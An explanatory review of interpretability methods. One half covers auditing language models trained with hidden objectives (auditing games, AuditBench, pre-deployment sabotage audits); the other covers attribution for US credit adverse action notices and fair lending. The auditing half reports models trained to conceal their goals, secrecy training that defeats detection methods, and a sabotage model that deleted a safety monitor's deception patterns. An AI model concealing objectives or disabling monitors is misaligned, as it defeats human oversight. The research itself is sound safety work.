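Asking the model about its objective didn't work, but taking it out of its role as an assistant sometimes did. In user persona sampling, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message. The model had learned to conceal its objective only when writing as the assistant, and the messages it wrote as a user sometimes revealed its objective. In third person sampling, the model completes a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. User persona sampling revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and third person sampling in 11.4%. An auditor would need about 83 user persona samples, on average, to see one revealing message, and would then have to recognise its importance.

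The teams with training data could search it by keyword or by meaning. Searching by meaning, or semantic search, converts a query and every document into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. chrisg777 objects that the SAEs may not have uncovered anything hidden, since semantic search could find the same information. But the search was unusually easy here because the training data contained documents that described the biases in plain words, and most real faults have no such description.

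The notes list three ways to use the SAEs. An auditor can give the model a sentence saying that the assistant shows concerning behaviour and see which latents are most active. She can look at the latents active on the word "Assistant", which may reflect the character the model has learned to play. Or she can start from a suspicious answer, such as a lasagne recipe with chocolate, set the suspected latents to negative values and check whether the chocolate disappears.

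Only the lasagne test comes close to attribution in the strict sense, because the other two methods select latents by their activity alone. Like other steering tests, the lasagne test shows that the latents can control the recipe but doesn't measure how much they contributed to it. Semantic search isn't attribution either, since a text can resemble a query without having influenced the model.

### Repeating the experiment on an open model

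Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the same hidden objective and released the model. They used the original synthetic documents but replaced reinforcement learning with preference training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. After they trained the model to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its objective, even when the automated questioner already knew it. User persona and third person sampling also stopped working, so a developer who wanted to conceal an objective might be able to block both methods.

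The researchers then examined the model with a general-purpose SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They summed each latent's activity on the assistant token over all the prompts in the preference data and looked at the 20 most active latents. One was active exactly where the model exploited a bias, such as at an unnecessary decimal point, a film recommendation or an appeal to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the biases.

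This latent might have been hard for an auditor to spot. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the biases when they examined it, and say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so a label based on that model would have revealed little about the biases. The evidence is also only correlational.

### Letting a language model run the audit

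People can play the auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how much each tool helps. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an automated investigator audited the original model using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

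Interpretability and semantic search were key to these successes. In one run, the investigator used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. Anthropic cautions that the success rates may not carry over to other models, because it developed and tested the investigator on the same game.

### Fourteen behaviours and 56 models

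Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested tools on a much wider range of models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that kept the secret or KTO, which also penalised answers that revealed it. The models trained with KTO were harder to audit. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

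The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. There were 16 runs for each target model and set-up.

| Tools | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
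| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0 |
| User persona sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion gives the model raw text without the chat format, and prefilling starts its answer with words the auditor chose. These tools helped only when another language model generated a varied set of prompts for them. On its own, the investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

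There were also five white-box tools, which read or change activations. They were a method that decodes the model's intermediate predictions, two kinds of steering, SAEs, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. The table shows the percentage-point difference in average success rate between these tools and chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Secrecy trained with SFT | Secrecy trained with KTO |
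|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From conversations | about 0 | −3.8 |

The average gain across the four groups is close to zero. Much of the reason is steering towards honesty, which often made the models report faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. On these figures, the other four tools would average a gain of about three points, still far below the best black-box tools.

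The lead of the black-box tools also depends on how the models were trained. Text completion reached 86.6% on models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training. The tool suited these models especially well because a model trained on plain documents is likely to reproduce their content when it continues plain text. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

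### Evidence that the investigator couldn't use

The SAEs helped the investigator find one behaviour, in which models criticised proposed laws on AI. In one group of runs, the investigator found it once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with SAEs. The active latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But it found the behaviour 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times each with two of the black-box tools.

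For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAEs revealed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming. Despite this relevant evidence, the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem a "tool-to-agent gap". The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is well behind the strongest models of 2026, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence.

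AuditBench also doesn't test attribution in the strict sense. Its SAE tool lists the most active latents on 50 general prompts, without scoring how much each contributes to a particular answer. The benchmark has no training-data search either, though that was one of the two most useful tools in the original game. Its results are therefore evidence against giving an automated investigator raw lists of latents, but they provide little evidence about what attribution could add once the investigator has found a suspicious answer.

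### How much a clean audit proves

Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors fail to find a hidden goal, this provides "some assurance". How much depends on how often such an audit succeeds. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden objective, and let $d$ be the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains after a clean result is

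$$P = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. With a success rate of 86.6%, the best in AuditBench, a clean audit would lower $p$ to 1.5%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and a clean audit would lower $p$ only to 8.0%. An auditor doesn't know which group a real model resembles.

Even these figures overstate how well the investigator would do in a real audit. It makes ten guesses whether or not it has found anything, and in the benchmark a classifier that has been given the answer picks out the right one. A real auditor would have to work out which guess was right, perhaps by testing each on new prompts. However, combining many runs could raise the success rate, as it did in the original game.

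### Audits before a model's release

Anthropic used automated auditing agents for the Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's safety tests. One agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looks for concerning behaviour, and the Claude 4 card describes its findings in detail. In tests, this agent found seven out of ten behaviours planted in models.

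In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions for comparison. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of the sabotage models got it running again by deleting the patterns the monitor used to detect deception. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, had two hours to classify the models.

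Bowman classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident that each of the three saboteurs was one, and gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being one. The automated reports and average scores had flagged only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it disappeared when the tester averaged over thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

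This audit used only what the models wrote, not their activations. That was enough because the saboteur models had not been trained to conceal their goals, and one even stated its goal in its written reasoning. The original game is the harder test, since the team that could only send prompts failed. Internal evidence is most likely to be worth the effort when a model behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

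### What an outside auditor could check

Suppose a system card reports that a latent tracks a hidden objective and that suppressing the latent removes the unwanted behaviour. An outside auditor with only API access couldn't verify this. To repeat the test, she would need the SAE, which doesn't come with the model's weights, and a way to read and change the model's activations. She should also change random latents by the same amount, as Birardi and Paulo did with the capitals, to check that the effect is specific to the reported latent.

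Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about how developers built and deployed the system, including its training data. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. This would be enough for patching, ablation or steering, and would address developers' fear of leaks.

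Critics argue that black-box audits depend too heavily on the inputs an auditor happens to try, since nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, and points out that black-box results are faithful to how a system behaves in practice, while an interpretation of a latent may not be.

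The two positions are compatible, and the experiments support parts of both. In the original game, only teams with more than black-box access succeeded, but one of them did so without SAEs, so training data may deserve as much attention from regulators as activations. The three best tools in AuditBench were black-box, but they require control over the raw text that the model receives, which an auditor doesn't have in an ordinary chat window. An agreement that grants "black-box access" should therefore specify whether it includes prefilling and prompts without the chat format.

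### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the current wording of its power to examine these models. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested isn't sufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

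Article 92 lets the Commission request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it doesn't mention weights or activations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July, specifies that access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may extend to every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

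The phrase "inspect and modify the system state" most naturally covers reading activations, patching them and steering, though the regulation doesn't use the words "activation" or "gradient". With the weights, an evaluator could also compute gradients and most attribution scores herself. Training data isn't on the list. The list isn't exhaustive, and employee-level access might include the data, but a provider could argue that a right of access to the model doesn't extend to its training data.

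To get this access, the Commission has to state the purpose of each request, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. To request weights, it would therefore need to explain why prompts aren't enough, and it could cite the API-only team's failure. Once the Commission has made a request, the provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could see the tests and adjust the model to pass them.

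The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider their ties to any provider, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must keep what they see confidential. Other researchers and people affected by a model's decisions gain no right of access. The power doesn't cover a bank's own credit-scoring model, which falls to financial supervisors.

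## Turning attributions into reasons for a refused loan

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit has to tell them why, in a letter called an adverse action notice. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act. If a machine-learning model made the decision, the lender usually needs an attribution method to identify the reasons for the notice.

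### What the notice must contain

The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. In *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the trade association America's Credit Unions explains that the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

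The CFPB's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that seems to have little to do with repaying a loan, such as the age of a car. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short.

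A notice can therefore be a list of four factors, much like the top of an attribution ranking without the numbers. It can help the applicant spot an error in her data, such as someone else's late payment. But it needn't show how much each factor mattered or what she could change to get the loan.

Some refusals can be explained without attribution. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it has to give the bankruptcy as the reason. Taking the reason from the rule also avoids ablation's problem with redundant facts.

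Other decisions combine a computer score with a loan officer's judgement. The reasons for a refusal must then come from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both stages if her score fell into a grey area and the officer then refused her. So the lender has to establish where in the process the refusal happened before it can attribute the refusal to particular facts about her.

The applicant may also receive a second list. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score has to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries about her credit. That list explains the score, not the lender's decision, so sending it doesn't satisfy ECOA.

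### One applicant and two baselines

A points scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several facts and adds them up, and the lender accepts anyone whose total reaches the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 95 and the scorecard uses three facts: how much of her credit card limits the applicant has used, how long her credit history is, and how often she has recently applied for credit. The lender can compare her with the average of all applicants or of those who only just passed.

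| | Card use | Length of history | Recent applications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |
| Her shortfall | 25 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Average just above the pass mark | 30 | 45 | 22 | 97 |
| Her shortfall | 10 | 20 | 7 | 37 |

Her main problem is card use when she is compared with all applicants, but the length of her credit history when she is compared with those who only just passed. Although the two comparisons can give different results, the CFPB's interpretation expressly accepts both, along with any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

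With only three factors, the lender could list all of them, and the interpretation doesn't require a particular order. The baseline matters more on a scorecard with a dozen factors, where it can determine which four appear on the notice. It can also determine whether the main reason is something the applicant can change, such as card balances she might pay down within months, or something only time can change, such as the length of her credit history.

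Neither comparison shows her how to get the loan. She needs 35 more points. If she closed the two largest gaps in the second comparison, she would have 30 + 45 + 15 = 90 points, and the lender would still refuse her. Closing the two largest gaps in the first would give her exactly 95. A counterfactual explanation would state which change in her data would have changed the decision, but Regulation B doesn't require one.

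Both comparisons are Shapley values. Let $s_i$ be the applicant's points for factor $i$ and $m_i$ the average in the comparison group. If the average stands in for any factor that is absent, the total with only the factors in $S$ present is

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} s_i + \sum_{i \notin S} m_i$$

Adding factor $i$ changes this total by $s_i - m_i$, whichever factors came before it, so the average over all orders is also

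$$\phi_i = s_i - m_i$$

A lender that runs SHAP on a scorecard therefore gets the shortfalls in the table with a minus sign, if it uses the same comparison group. The official interpretation in effect allows Shapley values for scorecards, with either of two baselines.

### From SHAP scores to reason codes

A machine-learning model usually doesn't give each factor a fixed number of points. In a model made of decision trees, the effect of heavy card use may depend on the applicant's income, so card use has no separate score to compare with an average. SHAP provides scores that can be used instead. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP to rank the factors behind predictions from XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the results of many small decision trees. The following invented example shows how a lender could turn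 such scores into a notice.

The lender first chooses the output to explain and a baseline. Suppose the model predicts the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the borrower won't repay. The baseline is −1.8, a 14% risk, and the applicant's prediction is −0.4, a 40% risk. SHAP divides the difference of 1.4 among the model's inputs, and a positive score means the input raised the predicted risk.

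Next, the lender combines the scores for the same fact. A model can't use the word "rent" directly, so the software splits home ownership into yes-or-no columns for "mortgage", "own", "rent" and "others". Each column gets its own SHAP score, and Geng and colleagues add the four scores to get one for home ownership.

The lender then sets aside any factor that lowered the risk, ranks the rest and takes the top four.

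| Factor | SHAP score | Place on the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | +0.55 | 1 |
| Home ownership (rent +0.18, mortgage +0.14, own +0.05) | +0.37 | 2 |
| Length of history | +0.33 | 3 |
| Recent applications | +0.30 | 4 |
| Debt relative to income | +0.20 | Not listed |
| Income | −0.35 | Not listed |

Finally, the lender's system converts each factor into a reason code, a standard phrase such as "length of credit history".

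Small mistakes can put a wrong reason on the notice. If the lender didn't combine the home ownership columns, none of them would make the top four, and debt would take fourth place. If the lender ranked the scores by size and ignored their signs, income would come third, and the notice would give the applicant's income as a reason for the refusal, even though that income had made refusal less likely.

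Combining columns is harder when a model has hundreds of inputs, many of which measure nearly the same thing. Ten measures of card use might each receive such a small share of the attribution that none makes the top four, even if together they outweigh everything else. The lender can merge them under one heading, but it must be specific and accurate. The official interpretation doesn't explain how broad the heading may be.

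A lender also has to choose its baseline carefully. Geng and colleagues used data on 39,239 loans that the online lender LendingClub made between 2007 and 2011. Everyone in the data had received a loan, so an average over it describes successful applicants, who are neither of the groups in the official interpretation. A lender that takes its baseline from past loans would have to check that the resulting reasons are similar to those from a comparison the interpretation approves.

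Geng and colleagues caution that SHAP scores alone don't show that a notice is legally sufficient. For a scorecard, SHAP reproduces an approved method exactly. But when a model's factors interact, the approved methods have no factor scores to use, so the claim that SHAP gives "substantially similar" results rests on an analogy.

### Testing commercial tools on credit models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested explanation tools that companies were already selling to lenders. Researchers from Stanford and FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, collaborated on the study. It is now partly out of date, because its data end in 2017 and the CFPB has since changed one of the rules it covered.

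The researchers trained four models on credit bureau records from a representative sample of US consumers: a logistic regression, an XGBoost model, a simple neural network that used a small subset of the available inputs, and a complex one that used hundreds. Seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) applied their tools to these models, and the researchers added some open-source tools. Four of the companies also contributed their own models, including an XGBoost model with a monotonicity constraint, which means raising an input can push the prediction in only one direction. This makes reasons easier to state because, for example, more late payments can never improve an applicant's score.

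Blattner and colleagues judged the tools by three criteria. Fidelity was whether a tool reliably identified inputs related to a particular prediction. Consistency was whether different tools identified the same inputs. Usability was whether the results helped someone act on them, such as an applicant trying to improve her chances or a lender trying to comply with the law. A tool can do well on fidelity and badly on usability. In the scorecard example, both sets of shortfalls are exactly right, but an applicant who worked only on the two largest shortfalls in the second set would still fail.

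The researchers applied these criteria to adverse action notices, fair-lending tests and the management of model risk, which includes checking how a model behaves when the economy changes. Some tools found relevant information about the models in all three areas, but no tool or approach was best in every area or on every task. Blattner and colleagues stress the importance of users' decisions in setting up and monitoring a tool, so a lender can't show that its notices are accurate just by naming the product it bought.

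Unlike a bank, the companies had only basic information about what some inputs measured, because the credit bureau required the researchers to mask the descriptions. They could therefore make less use of their knowledge of lending when building models. The funders included JPMorgan Chase, a large lender.

### Asking a language model for the reasons

A lender could give an applicant's file to a language model and ask why the credit model refused her. Geng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained an XGBoost model and a logistic regression on the LendingClub data, each with 24 inputs, and ranked the inputs for 500 loans by their contribution to the prediction.

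In the first test, the language models received the correct ranking and only had to return it as a list. They made one error in 3,000 runs, when Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". On a real notice, this would have been a false statement about the applicant. The test covered only lists of feature names, so it doesn't show how accurately the models would explain a ranking in full sentences.

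In the second test, the language models received the borrower's data and the predicted probability of default, but no ranking, and had to name the four most important inputs. In some runs the prompt also contained two worked examples. The table shows the average share of the correct four that the models named. Choosing four of the 24 inputs at random would give about 0.17.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
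|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Even in the best result, about two of the four reasons were wrong. Geng and colleagues suggest that, without examples, the models probably relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. The resulting reasons could sound sensible to the applicant and the bank's staff, which would make the errors hard to notice.

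Two of the scores for logistic regression are well below chance, and the reference ranking may be partly responsible. Geng and colleagues scored each input by multiplying its value by its coefficient. Unless they first centred the inputs on their averages, this measures each input's contribution relative to a baseline of zero. Income, which has large values, could then rank highly even for a borrower with an ordinary income. A language model that picked out unusual facts about the borrower would produce a different ranking, which might be the better one under the comparisons Regulation B approves. The XGBoost results don't have this problem because their SHAP scores used the average prediction as the baseline, but the language models did poorly there too.

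The experiment also differs from a lender's task in ways that could affect the scores. The researchers drew half of the 500 loans from those the credit model predicted would be repaid, and for those a lender would have had no refusal to explain. The prompts included whether the borrower eventually defaulted, which a lender can't know when deciding on an application.

These language models are well behind the strongest of 2026, but even a better one couldn't determine how the credit model works from one applicant's data and one probability. Two credit models can give the same applicant the same probability for different reasons. A language model that could query the credit model many times might work out the contributions, but it would then be carrying out an attribution method. Geng and colleagues recommend using language models only to put existing attribution results into words.

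### The withdrawn circulars and the remaining duty

The CFPB once gave lenders guidance on complex models in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing a loan even if, as the CFPB later put it, "black-box credit models" made those reasons difficult to identify. The next year, the CFPB said in Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2023) that a lender using artificial intelligence could not tick a common reason on the sample notices' checklist if none of those listed accurately described why it had refused the applicant.

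The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The duty itself comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it still applies. The official interpretation still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors a lender scored, with no exception for models that are hard to explain. A lender therefore still breaks the rule if it ticks a reason that played no part in its model's decision. But lenders no longer have a plain statement of how the rule applies to machine learning, and some may now be more willing to test its limits. They could argue about what counts as "proper use" of the CFPB's sample forms, which satisfies the requirement.

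The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but left the adverse action rules unchanged, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the amendments. In May the CFPB also narrowed separate rules on collecting data about small-business lending. Lenders covered by those rules no longer have to report why they denied loans, according to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. Those records could have helped a regulator notice a lender that gave nearly everyone the same four reasons.

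### Attribution in fair-lending tests

An adverse action notice explains one refusal, but a fair-lending test compares a lender's decisions about different groups. Until 2026, Regulation B endorsed an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for disparate impact if a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, such as women or people of a particular race. The lender could defend the practice by showing it met a legitimate business need, unless another practice could meet that need equally well with less harm.

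A lender can measure the harm without attribution by comparing approval rates. Attribution helps with the search for a less harmful alternative, because it shows which factors produce the difference in scores. Since Shapley values add up to the score minus the baseline, the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of the gaps in their average attributions:

$$\bar{f}_A - \bar{f}_B = \sum_i \big(\bar{\phi}_{i,A} - \bar{\phi}_{i,B}\big)$$

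Suppose half of the applicants on the earlier scorecard are men and half are women. The men average 47 points for card use, 40 for length of history and 21 for recent applications, a total of 108. The women average 43, 30 and 19, a total of 92. Length of history accounts for 10 points of the 16-point difference, so the lender should examine it first.

The calculation doesn't show that dropping the factor would help. A retrained model might recover much of the same information from other inputs, just as a biography can reveal gender without pronouns. The average gap can also mislead, because a small change in points would change the decision only for applicants near the pass mark. To find out whether a fairer model predicts repayment equally well, the lender has to build one and compare its predictions and approval rates with those of the current model.

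Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. It still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected trait, but only if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. An attribution can show that length of history lowers women's scores, but not why the lender chose to use it. At most, the lender's records might show that it knew about the effect, not that it intended it.

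Federal enforcement had already moved in this direction. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

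Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* describes the first, whose plaintiffs include the National Fair Housing Alliance and SolasAI, one of the seven companies in the FinRegLab study. SolasAI sells software for detecting and reducing discrimination in credit models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs argue that the Act allows disparate-impact claims and that the CFPB can't remove them. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second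 suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, with NCLC among their lawyers. The amended rule was still in force in early November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

Lenders still have legal reasons to run these tests. NCLC notes that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other loans secured on a home, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. Some state laws may allow such claims over credit cards, car loans and personal loans. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, regardless of what ECOA requires.

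## When explanation methods disagree about one decision

A lender that has chosen a baseline still has to choose an attribution method, and two respected methods can produce different explanations for the same refusal. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed a data scientist who had seen two explanations of a refused loan differ on whether the applicant's bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

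In interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, 22 said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all of them thought comparing the raw scores was pointless because different methods' scores are in different units. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, the order of those features, and whether each feature's score was positive or negative.

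### Six methods on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement among six methods. Two were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for slightly altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. The other four were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input), gradient times input, and integrated gradients. The data covered news articles, photographs, 1,000 German loan applicants, and 4,937 criminal defendants rated by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The models are dated, but SHAP and LIME are still standard tools.

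On COMPAS, the lists of top features overlapped a fair amount, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree. The data has only seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so any two lists must share at least three, and two random lists would share 71% on average. The order of the features is more informative. For a neural network trained on this data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loans, which have 20 features, and stronger still on the news articles, where most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the 11 top words the same rank.

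Some of the disagreement follows from the formulas. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed. The second pair multiplies by the feature's distance from a baseline, so a feature with a steep effect can score near zero if the applicant's value is close to the baseline.

How researchers divide the input also affects how closely methods agree. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. The comparison is loose because the two pairs use different methods, but it suggests that a lender who groups hundreds of inputs into a dozen factors may see less disagreement.

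### How practitioners chose

In a separate study, 25 researchers and data scientists each looked at five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. When they thought the two explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were about one explanation matching the participant's intuition, and 23% were about LIME and SHAP being suited to tabular data.

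Intuition is a poor guide to which explanation to trust, because people often want an explanation to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who rejects such an explanation because it looks odd would miss the fault.

Krishna and colleagues also report that, of 14 practitioners who had met disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) resolved them by an arbitrary rule or didn't know how to. Seven had a personal rule, five had no answer, and the other two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

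### Criteria for faithfulness disagree as well

Measuring faithfulness sounds like the obvious way to settle the matter. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria apply to an explanation that names a set of features $R$. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when those features are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those features remain:

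$$\text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. Suppose a lender gives a risk score of 0.6 to anyone with high debts, a recently missed payment, or both. It adds 0.3 for a short time in the job and refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. An applicant with all three risk factors scores 0.9.

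| Reason given | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debts | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Missed payment | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Short time in job | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The applicant's job is the best explanation by comprehensiveness, because when either her debts or her missed payment is removed, the other makes up for it. Her job is the worst explanation by sufficiency, and the Shapley values of all three features are equal. These measures all describe effects on her score, but she wants to know why the lender refused her. Her job made no difference to that decision, because she would have scored 0.6 without it and still been refused.

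A third criterion, infidelity, applies to a full list of scores $\phi$. It changes the input by random amounts $I$ and checks how well the scores predict the result:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Shanklin and colleagues show that eight faithfulness criteria differ only in which altered inputs they compare with the original, what they count as a good result for each, and how they combine the results. They argue that none of the eight is the correct measure of faithfulness in general. The explanation "high debts" could mean that the refusal depended on the debts or that the debts were enough for a refusal, and no one can test it until someone specifies which.

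Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing adverse action notices. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to using a particular faithfulness criterion. The criterion favours notices whose factors tend to be in the sets that lower the risk score most when replaced with the approved profile's values. The rules on notices support some of the choices in this criterion but leave others open. If the approved profile had none of the three problems, the procedure couldn't choose between the reasons in the table.

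### What a SHAP score leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that you can't reliably infer from a positive SHAP score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the feature doesn't matter. People often make both inferences. The result covers SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method that is both complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference from the baseline. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

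The proof also requires that the baseline include values outside the range of values around the applicant that the question covers, and that the kind of model be flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that range. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

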